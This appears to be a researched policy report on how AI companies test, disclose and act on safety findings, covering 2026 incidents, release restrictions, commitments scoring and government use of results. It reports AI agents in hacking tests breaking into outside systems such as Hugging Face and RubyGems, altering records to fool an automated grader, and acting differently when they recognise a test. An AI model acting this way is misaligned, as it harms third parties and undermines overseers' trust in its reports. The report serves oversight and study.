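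In July Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had been less certain about the OpenAI case. Nobody had been physically hurt, so only the part of the law about models that deceive their developers could apply. That part also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk, which they thought would be the hardest condition to meet. They also noted that the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI's technical report partly answered this in August, 16 days after Snow spoke. The models had sometimes tried to erase or alter records to fool the automated grader, but OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to mislead human reviewers. This makes it easier to argue that there was deception, but does not settle whether catastrophic risk had risen. Arnold and Llerena object that, under such a law, officials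 often need a report before they can tell whether an incident meets the conditions for one.

European law is less clear on this point. The EU's duty to report serious incidents already applied when the Hugging Face intrusion happened, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. It is also uncertain how far the duty covers a research model that a company never put on the market.

### How much credit the disclosures deserve

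Anthropic's July report is the best evidence here that a company will volunteer damaging facts. Neither of the victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything, so the company could probably have kept quiet for longer. Instead, it published within a week and urged other developers to check their own records. It later publicly corrected its explanation and released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident for others to examine.

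OpenAI had less choice about admitting its role, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI system in their evidence. But OpenAI also revealed the warnings its staff had misjudged, which no outsider could have found in Hugging Face's records. Meta disclosed far less. *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed its incident after The Information had learned of it, and promised more details once it had established the facts.

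One disclosure also led to others. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, Anthropic then alerted Irregular, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about another incident. A legal reporting deadline alone would not have started this chain, because a company cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. The law would also have had to require companies to monitor their tests or search old records.

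However, the first public warning came from a victim that was good at detecting intrusions. Without that warning and OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic might not have examined its transcripts until much later. Google's silence also shows that a company can learn of such incidents and decide on its own not to tell the public.

The companies also did not find everything themselves. On 28 July OpenAI said it had identified no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. In September outside researchers reported that its agents had exchanged thousands of messages through public wikis and, in May, had attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service. Willison records both cases, as well as a later Wikimedia Foundation investigation that found unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents on the foundation's sites. These cases may have been less severe than the Hugging Face intrusion, so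 OpenAI's July statement may still be true, but its early disclosures were an incomplete account of what its agents had done.

### Changes to testing

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, then shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It has since tightened the isolation around high-risk work and extended its automated monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An alert alone might not have been enough, since staff who investigated the 27 June alert let the test continue. So OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

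Anthropic has set requirements for outside partners that test its unreleased models that lack safeguards against hacking, and has added live monitors that can block dangerous actions. Its pre-release tests now include a faulty capture-the-flag task whose only solution lies outside the permitted area. In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is still high for conduct that Anthropic is trying to eliminate. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so it is unclear how well the result applies outside a simulation.

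Irregular paused its tests and added safeguards. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on internet access, monitoring and incident notices with outside testers. UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is adding monitors that can stop a run in progress. It is also checking that models can solve each task in the intended way. But a model without internet access may look less capable than it is, because it cannot download the tools a real attacker would use.

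Testers have also begun to measure the behaviour they had not expected. OpenAI hid a second flag that gave Astra a chance to attack the infrastructure around its task, and the UK AISI simulated internet access being left on by accident, which closely resembles the fault in Irregular's tests.

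## Do companies act on what the tests find?

Companies often fix the faults that testers report, sometimes within a day. They have also held models back, though less often, and it can be hard to tell whether a test result was the reason. A company that learns of a fault can fix it, add a safeguard around it, restrict or delay the release, or release the model anyway. Companies have done all four since 2025, and Anthropic did three of them within a few months with its Mythos models.

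### Repairs after the 2025 government tests

The best-documented repairs followed tests by CAISI and the UK AISI. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse websites and operate a computer for its user. CAISI had studied an early version but attacked the product after release. It found two security flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

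OpenAI says CAISI at first thought the two flaws were useless to attackers because of the product's other protections, and saw the danger only on further analysis. CyberScoop attributes the mistake to OpenAI's engineers instead. In either case, if the test had been shorter, the flaws might have been reported as harmless.

The UK AISI worked with OpenAI from May to August 2025 on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers, the filters that look for prohibited content. OpenAI does not say whether it fixed every reported problem or how long each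 fix took.

OpenAI also had 16 researchers with biosafety-relevant PhDs attack ChatGPT Agent. Of their 110 attempts, 16 exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds, and engineers deployed fixes before the launch, VentureBeat reports.

Both institutes tested Anthropic's classifiers before and after the company deployed them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's repairs but not how long they took. The company patched some weaknesses. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack, which is more work than blocking a single example. The testers had recently used an automated system to produce another universal jailbreak. Anthropic said it was using that jailbreak to improve its safeguards, but did not say it had blocked it.

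NIST refers readers to the companies' own posts for details, so those posts are the main public evidence of what the companies fixed. Each company chose its own examples, and neither lists any findings it decided not to act on.

A fix can also leave the wider weakness in place. OpenAI retrained the agent in its Atlas browser to resist prompt injections that the company's automated red team had found. Digital Watch's *Atlas agent mode fortifies OpenAI's ChatGPT security* still describes prompt injection as a likely long-term problem for such agents.

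### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to make generally available. In Anthropic's tests, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company reasoned that this ability would help defenders but could also speed up attacks if anyone could use it. It therefore gave the model to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software, on terms that limited its use to cybersecurity.

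This is the clearest public case of a company changing its release plans because of test findings. Feffer and colleagues had found no such case in the six exercises they reviewed.

Anthropic's safety rules did not require the restriction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. Under that policy, the company assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It dealt with hacking separately. Anthropic's leaders were thus stricter than the policy required, but other leaders could have followed the same policy and released the model.

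The restriction also did not apply to Anthropic's staff. Before letting them use an early version widely, the company reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours, which it had never done before. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February, six weeks before the system card came out. Anthropic found some of the problems in its own safety processes only after staff had started using the model. In its risk report, Anthropic describes the model as "used heavily" inside the company for coding and other work.

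Nine weeks after the system card, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, this time relying on an added safeguard. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the filter cautiously, so it also diverts some legitimate scientific and security work, though the company expected this to happen less over time.

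A model with such a filter still has the dangerous ability, and the filter protects people only when it detects a dangerous request. The case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depended on tests of the filter, including the bounty programme in which nobody found a universal jailbreak. The nine weeks gave Anthropic time to build and test the filter, and gave the partners a head start on repairing their software.

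### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several further restrictions, including a six-week delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as a delay to a public release. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei applying it to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest.

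Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson quotes Amodei as writing that "they were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

The pause on releases is a good example of a company acting on what it finds, because Anthropic examined a safeguard, judged it inadequate and held back products. But Amodei gave no test scores, so outsiders cannot tell how far the classifiers fell short. The pretraining delay is weaker evidence. Amodei said no incident had prompted it and it was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Anthropic had not yet trained the next model, so nobody could have found a fault in it.

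Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay makes dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). One reason for the difference is that Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can use what it learns when it finally trains the AI model.

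Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's measures, an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The group's model predicts that applying this wait throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

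These forecasts estimate when capabilities arrive, but not what Anthropic achieves with the extra time. The benefit could be far greater than a delay of two or three days suggests if six weeks of security work stopped someone from stealing the model. If the work achieved little, the delay would be most of the benefit.

A delay is also weaker evidence of a company's priorities if it costs the company little. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Unconfirmed rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend and may have contributed to the rise, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster. Reassigning staff may cost Anthropic more. It had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work, and was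 moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models.

OpenAI has also stopped work for safety reasons, but only after a fault had harmed another company. Chief executive Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Releasing with problems unresolved

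Companies also release models while important questions remain open. Later in 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which had the strongest overall hacking abilities of any models it had released. In their system card, Anthropic acknowledged "increased uncertainty" in its risk assessment because of the incidents during hacking tests. In July OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after blocking the jailbreaks that the UK AISI had reported, although the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Both companies took the findings into account and judged their safeguards good enough for the remaining risk.

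Some problems that tests find can't be fixed quickly. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic warned that, without further progress, its alignment methods "could easily be inadequate to prevent catastrophic misaligned action" in significantly more advanced systems. It did not specify how advanced, so when it released a more capable model two months later, nobody outside the company could tell whether the release disregarded the warning.

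Short testing periods make it easier to release a model with faults that nobody has found. In April 2025 METR reported that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time, with only simple software around the model, and that more effort would probably have revealed greater abilities. Apollo's three days with Astra and the UK AISI's unfinished tests showed that the problem remained in September 2026. Three cases are too few to show whether testing periods are generally getting shorter, and companies' own staff test for longer than outsiders do. But the UK AISI's months of work on OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 show what testers can do with more time, and OpenAI concluded that continuing collaborations can be more valuable than one-off pre-release tests.

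Late testing also limits what a company can do about a result. If testers report a serious fault two days before launch, engineers may have time to block the particular attack but not to carry out the kind of safeguard redesign that Anthropic did in 2025. The company would have to postpone the launch to do more.

In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of the leading companies wrote that each company faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They are well placed to know, but a company can also use this argument to excuse its own decisions. Fortune (2026) observed in September that two of the leading companies seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a more capable rival.

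Amodei thinks competition can also help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. His evidence is his own hiring experience. It is too early to know whether other companies will copy the November delay.

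### Why a count of fixes does not measure risk

If a company finds and fixes 12 jailbreaks, how much this helps depends on how many the model had to begin with. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of finding any particular jailbreak in a month of work, independently of the others. If the model has *N* jailbreaks, the chance that the attacker finds at least one is 1 − 0.95ᴺ.

| Jailbreaks before the fixes | Jailbreaks after 12 fixes | Attacker's chance before | Attacker's chance after |
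|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 54% | 14% |
| 50 | 38 | 92% | 86% |
| 200 | 188 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The company could truthfully report 12 fixes in all three cases, but the fixes make a large difference in the first and almost none in the third. The table may understate the benefit, because red teamers and attackers both tend to find the easiest jailbreaks first. A redesign like Anthropic's can also block many related attacks at once.

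Somebody else might have found the same faults anyway. If OpenAI's own staff would have discovered the flaws in ChatGPT Agent a month later, CAISI's test saved users a month of exposure, which is valuable but less so than preventing all the harm an attacker could have done. Other faults might never have caused harm. OpenAI points out that the UK AISI had inside information and could test without being banned, so it found some failures that real attackers would have had much more trouble reaching.

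The next model may also be riskier even if its safeguards are better. In the first row of the table, the attacker's chance of success falls to about a quarter of what it was. If the new model let a successful attacker do five times as much damage, the expected harm would still rise by about a third. Anthropic described a real example in April 2026. It judged Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained "by essentially all available measures", but rated the overall risk from misalignment, though very low, as higher than for earlier models. The model rarely misbehaved, but it was so capable that the misbehaviour was very concerning when it did occur.

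### The missing comparison

To measure what testing achieves, researchers would need to compare the harm that occurs with and without it. No responsible company would release a dangerous model untested for an experiment, but smaller comparisons are possible. A company could keep a copy of its safeguards from before a round of testing and repairs, then ask new attackers to try both versions without telling them which is which. The results would show whether the repairs work against new attacks as well as the ones that prompted them.

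The company could also compare how many attempts at serious misuse succeeded per million conversations before and after a repair. It would have to use the same monitor throughout, because switching to a better one would catch more misuse and could make a useful repair look harmful. It would also need to account for changes in who was using the model.

Two independent red teams could help estimate how many faults remain, with a method biologists use to count fish. If one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 4, or 30. The teams have found 18 different faults between them, so about 12 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the easy faults. CAISI and the UK AISI both attacked Anthropic's classifiers in 2025, but they worked in partnership, and Anthropic does not say which institute found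 which fault.

The closest evidence to a before-and-after comparison from government testing comes from the UK AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025. According to OpenAI, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Universal attacks then required sophisticated techniques, and developing them triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned the attacker. This judgement is useful because it comes from people who attacked the system repeatedly, but OpenAI published no figures with it.

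In an early test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's classifiers reduced successful jailbreaks by more than 80%, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system*. This figure, like the UK AISI's measurements of how long its experts need to break a model, shows how well a safeguard resists attack. But no company or government institute appears to have published a comparison of real harm before and after it fixed the faults its red teams found.

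The same gap makes it hard to judge the restricted release of Mythos Preview, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with the model in April. Researchers could get part of the answer by listing the software flaws that Anthropic's partners fixed before the public release in June, then checking how many of those flaws attackers later tried to exploit on unpatched computers.

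## How complete and accurate are companies' safety reports?

The largest American AI companies publish detailed safety reports, but they often leave out information readers need, and some reports have come late or not at all. Outsiders can spot missing results fairly easily, but they need access to the model, the test or the company's records to show that a published result is wrong. Researchers have therefore learned much more about how complete the reports are than about how accurate they are.

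### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and outside experts;
2. share information about risks with other companies and governments;
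3. protect the weights of unreleased models;
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
5. help people identify AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests;
7. study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. support the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The first commitment was fairly specific. Companies would bring in independent experts for every major public release and pay significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, the effects of connecting models to tools, models that copy themselves, and bias. The second was looser, since companies only had to "work toward" sharing information and to join a forum for developing common standards. Only the sixth required them to publish anything, which included the results of adversarial testing and, as far as they could responsibly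 disclose them, safety evaluations.

Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that the July text did not explain how red-team results should affect a release. The text also did not specify whether outside experts would test the final model or an earlier version that might still change. It applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so a company behind the frontier could release a new model without its promises applying. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own best one. The White House did not set up a way to check whether companies complied.

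### Scoring 16 companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, made the most thorough attempt to check whether companies kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies, which gave 480 scores. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero if the documents were inadequate or the researchers found none. Two researchers scored every item separately. They agreed on 363, and the whole team discussed the rest.

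The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%.

The average score for red teaming was 35%. Seven companies documented internal red teaming and eight documented external red teaming, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for covering all the listed risks.

The companies averaged 53% for information sharing, which makes them look more open than they were. All 16 got one of the four available points because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. They averaged 37.5% on the other three. Nine companies showed that they shared non-public information with other companies, and seven belonged to a forum that passed on information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing with government, because of their agreements with the institute.

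Security of model weights had the lowest average score, 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A table in the full paper shows an average of 23% because it gives Palantir full marks, while the text lists Palantir among the 11 companies with zero. With only 16 companies and three indicators, one company's marks can noticeably change an average.

All 16 companies that were scored on public reporting described what their models could do, which helps to sell them, but only five published results of adversarial testing.

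### How Amazon got 67%

Amazon's marks show how the method works.

| Commitment | Points | Where Amazon lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 1 of 3 | No evidence of outside red teamers, or of tests for self-copying and tool use |
| Information sharing | 3 of 4 | No evidence of sharing with government |
| Weight security | 1 of 3 | No evidence of a programme against insider threats, or of limits on which staff can reach the weights |
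| Reports from outsiders | 1 of 2 | No new bounty or contest, though an existing programme covers AI |
| Marking AI content | 4 of 4 | None |
| Public reporting | 6 of 7 | Described its red teaming but not the results |
| Research on social risks | 3 of 4 | No evidence that its trust and safety team has real authority |
| Society's challenges | 1 of 3 | Commercial services did not count; no evidence of helping citizens understand AI |
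| Total | 20 of 30 | |

Amazon scored 20 out of 30 points, or 66.7%. It received one of those points for marking AI-generated audio, because its Nova model did not produce any audio. The total gives public reporting more than twice the weight of red teaming, because public reporting has seven indicators and red teaming has three. If all eight commitments counted equally, Amazon would score 61%.

The researchers may not have applied every standard evenly. They took a point from Amazon because they found no evidence that it tested for self-copying or the effects of tool use. They gave Anthropic the same point without mentioning either test in their brief explanation, although the document they cite may cover both.

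### What the scores can and cannot measure

The study measures what companies disclosed, so a zero does not mean a company did nothing. Amazon could have hired outside red teamers without announcing it. Microsoft scored only one of three points for red teaming, despite its red team's extensive work. Apart from the sixth commitment, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did.

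A high score does not show that a company's models are safe, either. A company would earn the point for internal red teaming whether its staff spent a week or a year on it, and whether or not engineers fixed the problems found. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct seemed to contradict those steps.

The companies can fairly object to some of the scoring. Meta argued that it had shared information by publishing details of its models' abilities and limits, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure, which the commitment's text does not clearly require. When Transformer asked Meta in 2024 why it did not appear to test for self-copying, Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying. Some promises were also a poor fit for some companies. For example, protecting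 model weights matters little to a company that mostly builds products on other companies' models.

Wang and colleagues accept that a company may withhold information for security reasons, or because it isn't allowed to reveal what it has told a government. But at least one company had published enough to satisfy each indicator on the security of model weights, which suggests the others could say more without making the weights easier to steal. Wang and colleagues also praise Anthropic for keeping a web page that lists each of its promises alongside what it has done about it.

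### Indexes of company conduct

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies' average score for openness fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall reflects changes in the scoring and in the group of companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several of the 100 indicators harder to satisfy and scored companies such as DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The index also covers topics other than safety, such as how companies acquire training data, so a company could lose points while reporting its safety tests as fully as before. Klyman and Bommasani worked on both this index and the White House study, so the two are not fully independent.

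The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) deals more directly with safety. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a company survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing, but no company got more than a C+ for risk assessment. The experts evidently thought that the best companies were better at disclosing their tests than at conducting them. The grades are expert opinions rather than measurements, and the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential. At least one panel member, David Krueger, is a strong critic of the industry, and called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that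 the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models came close to danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as the voluntary system eroding before governments have a durable replacement. In system cards, companies judge their models against their own policies, so a company that loosens its policy can more easily report that it has complied.

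Chinese companies publish much less about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests without publishing the results, and a count of every release since 2021 is a poor guide to how they treat their most capable models now.

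### Late, thin and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing a model card for it. On 3 April 2025, Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the company considered the release "experimental". According to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google published a card on 16 April that did not mention outside testers. On 28 April it added a reference to external testers without saying who they were.

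Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states that the company publishes a detailed technical report once per model family, after the series becomes generally available. Under that policy, the public could use a model before seeing the fullest account of its tests.

OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", Fortune reported. Skipping reports for less advanced models may be a reasonable way to save effort, but the company decides which models count as frontier. In July xAI released Grok 4, its most advanced model, without a model card. It said it had tested the model internally but gave no details, according to Nolan (2025). Two months later xAI published a card for a related model, Grok 4 Fast, in which it said it had tested a "near-final" version before release.

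Many smaller developers publish model cards that contain little about safety. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% described the model's design and how its developers measured performance, but few described safety tests in any depth.

Google did better with its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that the company gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026. Google described its safety work 13 days later in a post by Dragan and Popa. The accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* is more than 90 pages long and has separate sections on outside testing for weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation.

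In the United States, the argument is now partly about law, because California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In a framework published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no tiers in the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that the framework sets out how its existing practices meet regulatory requirements (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

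Astra's card contains a lot of evidence about loss of control, including the tests of whether the model would attack systems outside its task. But OpenAI did not give the rating it had promised, so readers have to infer how dangerous the company considers Astra in this respect from dozens of separate results. Whether the omission is illegal is for the state's Attorney General and the courts to decide.

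### Who tested three 2026 models

Companies also give outside testers very different conditions, as three models from autumn 2026 show.

| Model and release | Outside tester and subject | Time | What the company supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Apollo Research: deception | 3 days | A near-final version, with its written reasoning on two of the days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | METR: skill at AI research | 10 business days | The model with visible reasoning, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and a staff interview |
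| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | SecureBio: biological misuse | 18 days from first access to final report | Several versions with different safeguards |

METR had much more time than Apollo, but its conclusions depended more on the company. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on information from Anthropic and on what it already knew about earlier models, supplemented by a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary in the system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers cannot tell from the card whether Anthropic removed anything important.

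The biosecurity group SecureBio published its own account of its testing, the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which dates each step. The group received the model on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, and received updated versions on 6 November. It had found that an early version, with the outer filters turned off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused them all. Versions with full safeguards had refused such requests throughout, so the fault would have mattered only if somebody had got past the filters.

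According to SecureBio's dates, it had a week with the updated versions before it delivered its final report, and the model launched four days later. SecureBio also disclosed which layer of the safeguards was weak and that OpenAI repaired it. It published all this on 2 December, two weeks after the release, too late to help anyone deciding whether to adopt the model on its first day.

### Checking whether reports are accurate

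A statement in a card can be accurate when written but out of date by publication. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 contains observations that METR made on 23 September about an early version of the model. METR (2026) published them on its own site on 9 November. By then it had completed another assessment based on much more internal information, and it directed readers to that assessment for its broader view.

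Later tests can also add to a card without contradicting it. On 1 December, UK AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which reports results from a new simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. Both models broke in with their hacking safeguards disabled. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for almost three months when the results were published.

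Companies sometimes publish a number without the information needed to interpret it. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated behaviour audits of Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Readers therefore cannot tell how far to discount the audits. OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol on replayed coding tasks went some way towards such an estimate.

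None of these cases shows a company publishing a false test result, but that is weak evidence that companies never do, because few outsiders can repeat the tests on the same version of a model. Outsiders learn more when a company revises its own account, as Anthropic did after the hacking incidents, or gives a reviewer such as METR access to its records.

More complete reports would not solve this problem by themselves. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard format for presenting test results, warns that developers could use a high completeness score as evidence of good testing, although the score measures only how well they documented their tests.

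### Good and bad reasons for leaving things out

A card should not include information that would help people do harm, such as a working jailbreak or the laboratory steps that a model explained correctly to a biology tester. Companies also have reason to keep test questions private, since later models might learn the answers in training and make the test useless. Details of how a company protects its weights could help someone steal them. A company may also have agreed to keep a government's classified results or a tester's identity confidential.

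Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to leave out safety results. A competitor might gain from learning how a company trained its model or built its filters, but would gain very little from learning how long outsiders had to test it. Neither the risk of misuse nor trade secrecy explains why a company would omit the dates of a test, the version tested, the number of serious faults or whether engineers fixed them. OpenAI's omission of risk tiers is also hard to justify for these reasons, because a number from one to three would barely help an attacker.

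Whether to publish jailbreak success rates is a harder question, because customers can use them to compare models, but attackers can also use them to choose which model and subject to try first. A company could publish the rate after repairing the weakness. SecureBio's report shows that this can work, since it describes the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra without explaining how to evade biological screening.

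Companies can also give sensitive details to officials in private, but customers and independent researchers then cannot see or use them. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a study of 13 organisations, finds that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly favour private disclosure, and argues that it cannot create public trust by itself.

Fear of criticism also gives companies a reason to disclose less. Anthropic was criticized over the 43% figure because it had measured and published it, while a company that had never looked for the problem would have had nothing to explain. Indexes that give credit for disclosure partly offset this disincentive, but companies can still expect their most candid disclosures to attract the worst press coverage.

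## Can governments use what companies tell them?

A private warning to officials protects people only if the officials can act on it. Officials in the United States and Britain can usually alert the company, and American officials have also restricted access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. There is much less evidence that either government has used test results to repair its own systems or to prepare banks, hospitals and power companies for an attack. Since June 2026 the American government has done more of this work in secret, so outsiders often can't tell whether officials used a result well.

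### Five ways to respond

| Response | United States | Britain | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the company | CAISI; the NSA "as appropriate" | UK AISI | OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent after CAISI's 2025 tests |
| Repair government systems | Each agency, with help from the NSA and CISA | Departments, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre | None published |
| Prepare infrastructure operators | The clearinghouse for software flaws; early access for trusted partners | National Cyber Security Centre | Officials cleared trusted partners from June to September 2026 |
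| Tell the public | CAISI, until June 2026 | UK AISI, within its confidentiality terms | UK AISI's December 2026 results for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Stop or restrict a release | Commerce Department, through export controls | UK AISI has no such power | The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

Repairs to government systems are the hardest to trace. When President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House said the order was meant to secure critical infrastructure and strengthen "the government's own cyber defenses", PBS reported. The White House added that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Given that purpose, officials should judge the scheme by what they fix. But neither government appears to have published a case in which a company's test result led it to repair one of its own systems. Officials would have good reason to keep such a repair quiet while other users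 still had the same flaw, so the lack of published cases is only weak evidence that they have made none.

There is more evidence about infrastructure operators. The White House launched its clearinghouse for software flaws in mid-July, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). CNBC also reported that officials had begun deciding which organisations got early access to the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

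Court papers later supported part of CNBC's account. In October the government listed 28 messages in which officials told AI companies which trusted partners they had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI announced its limited launch of GPT-5.6, so officials were clearing early users five weeks before the date on the written framework for doing so. The White House can still say that it doesn't approve releases, because choosing a model's first customers is a different decision, but that choice gives officials considerable control over a launch. The list does not show what the partners fixed during their early access.

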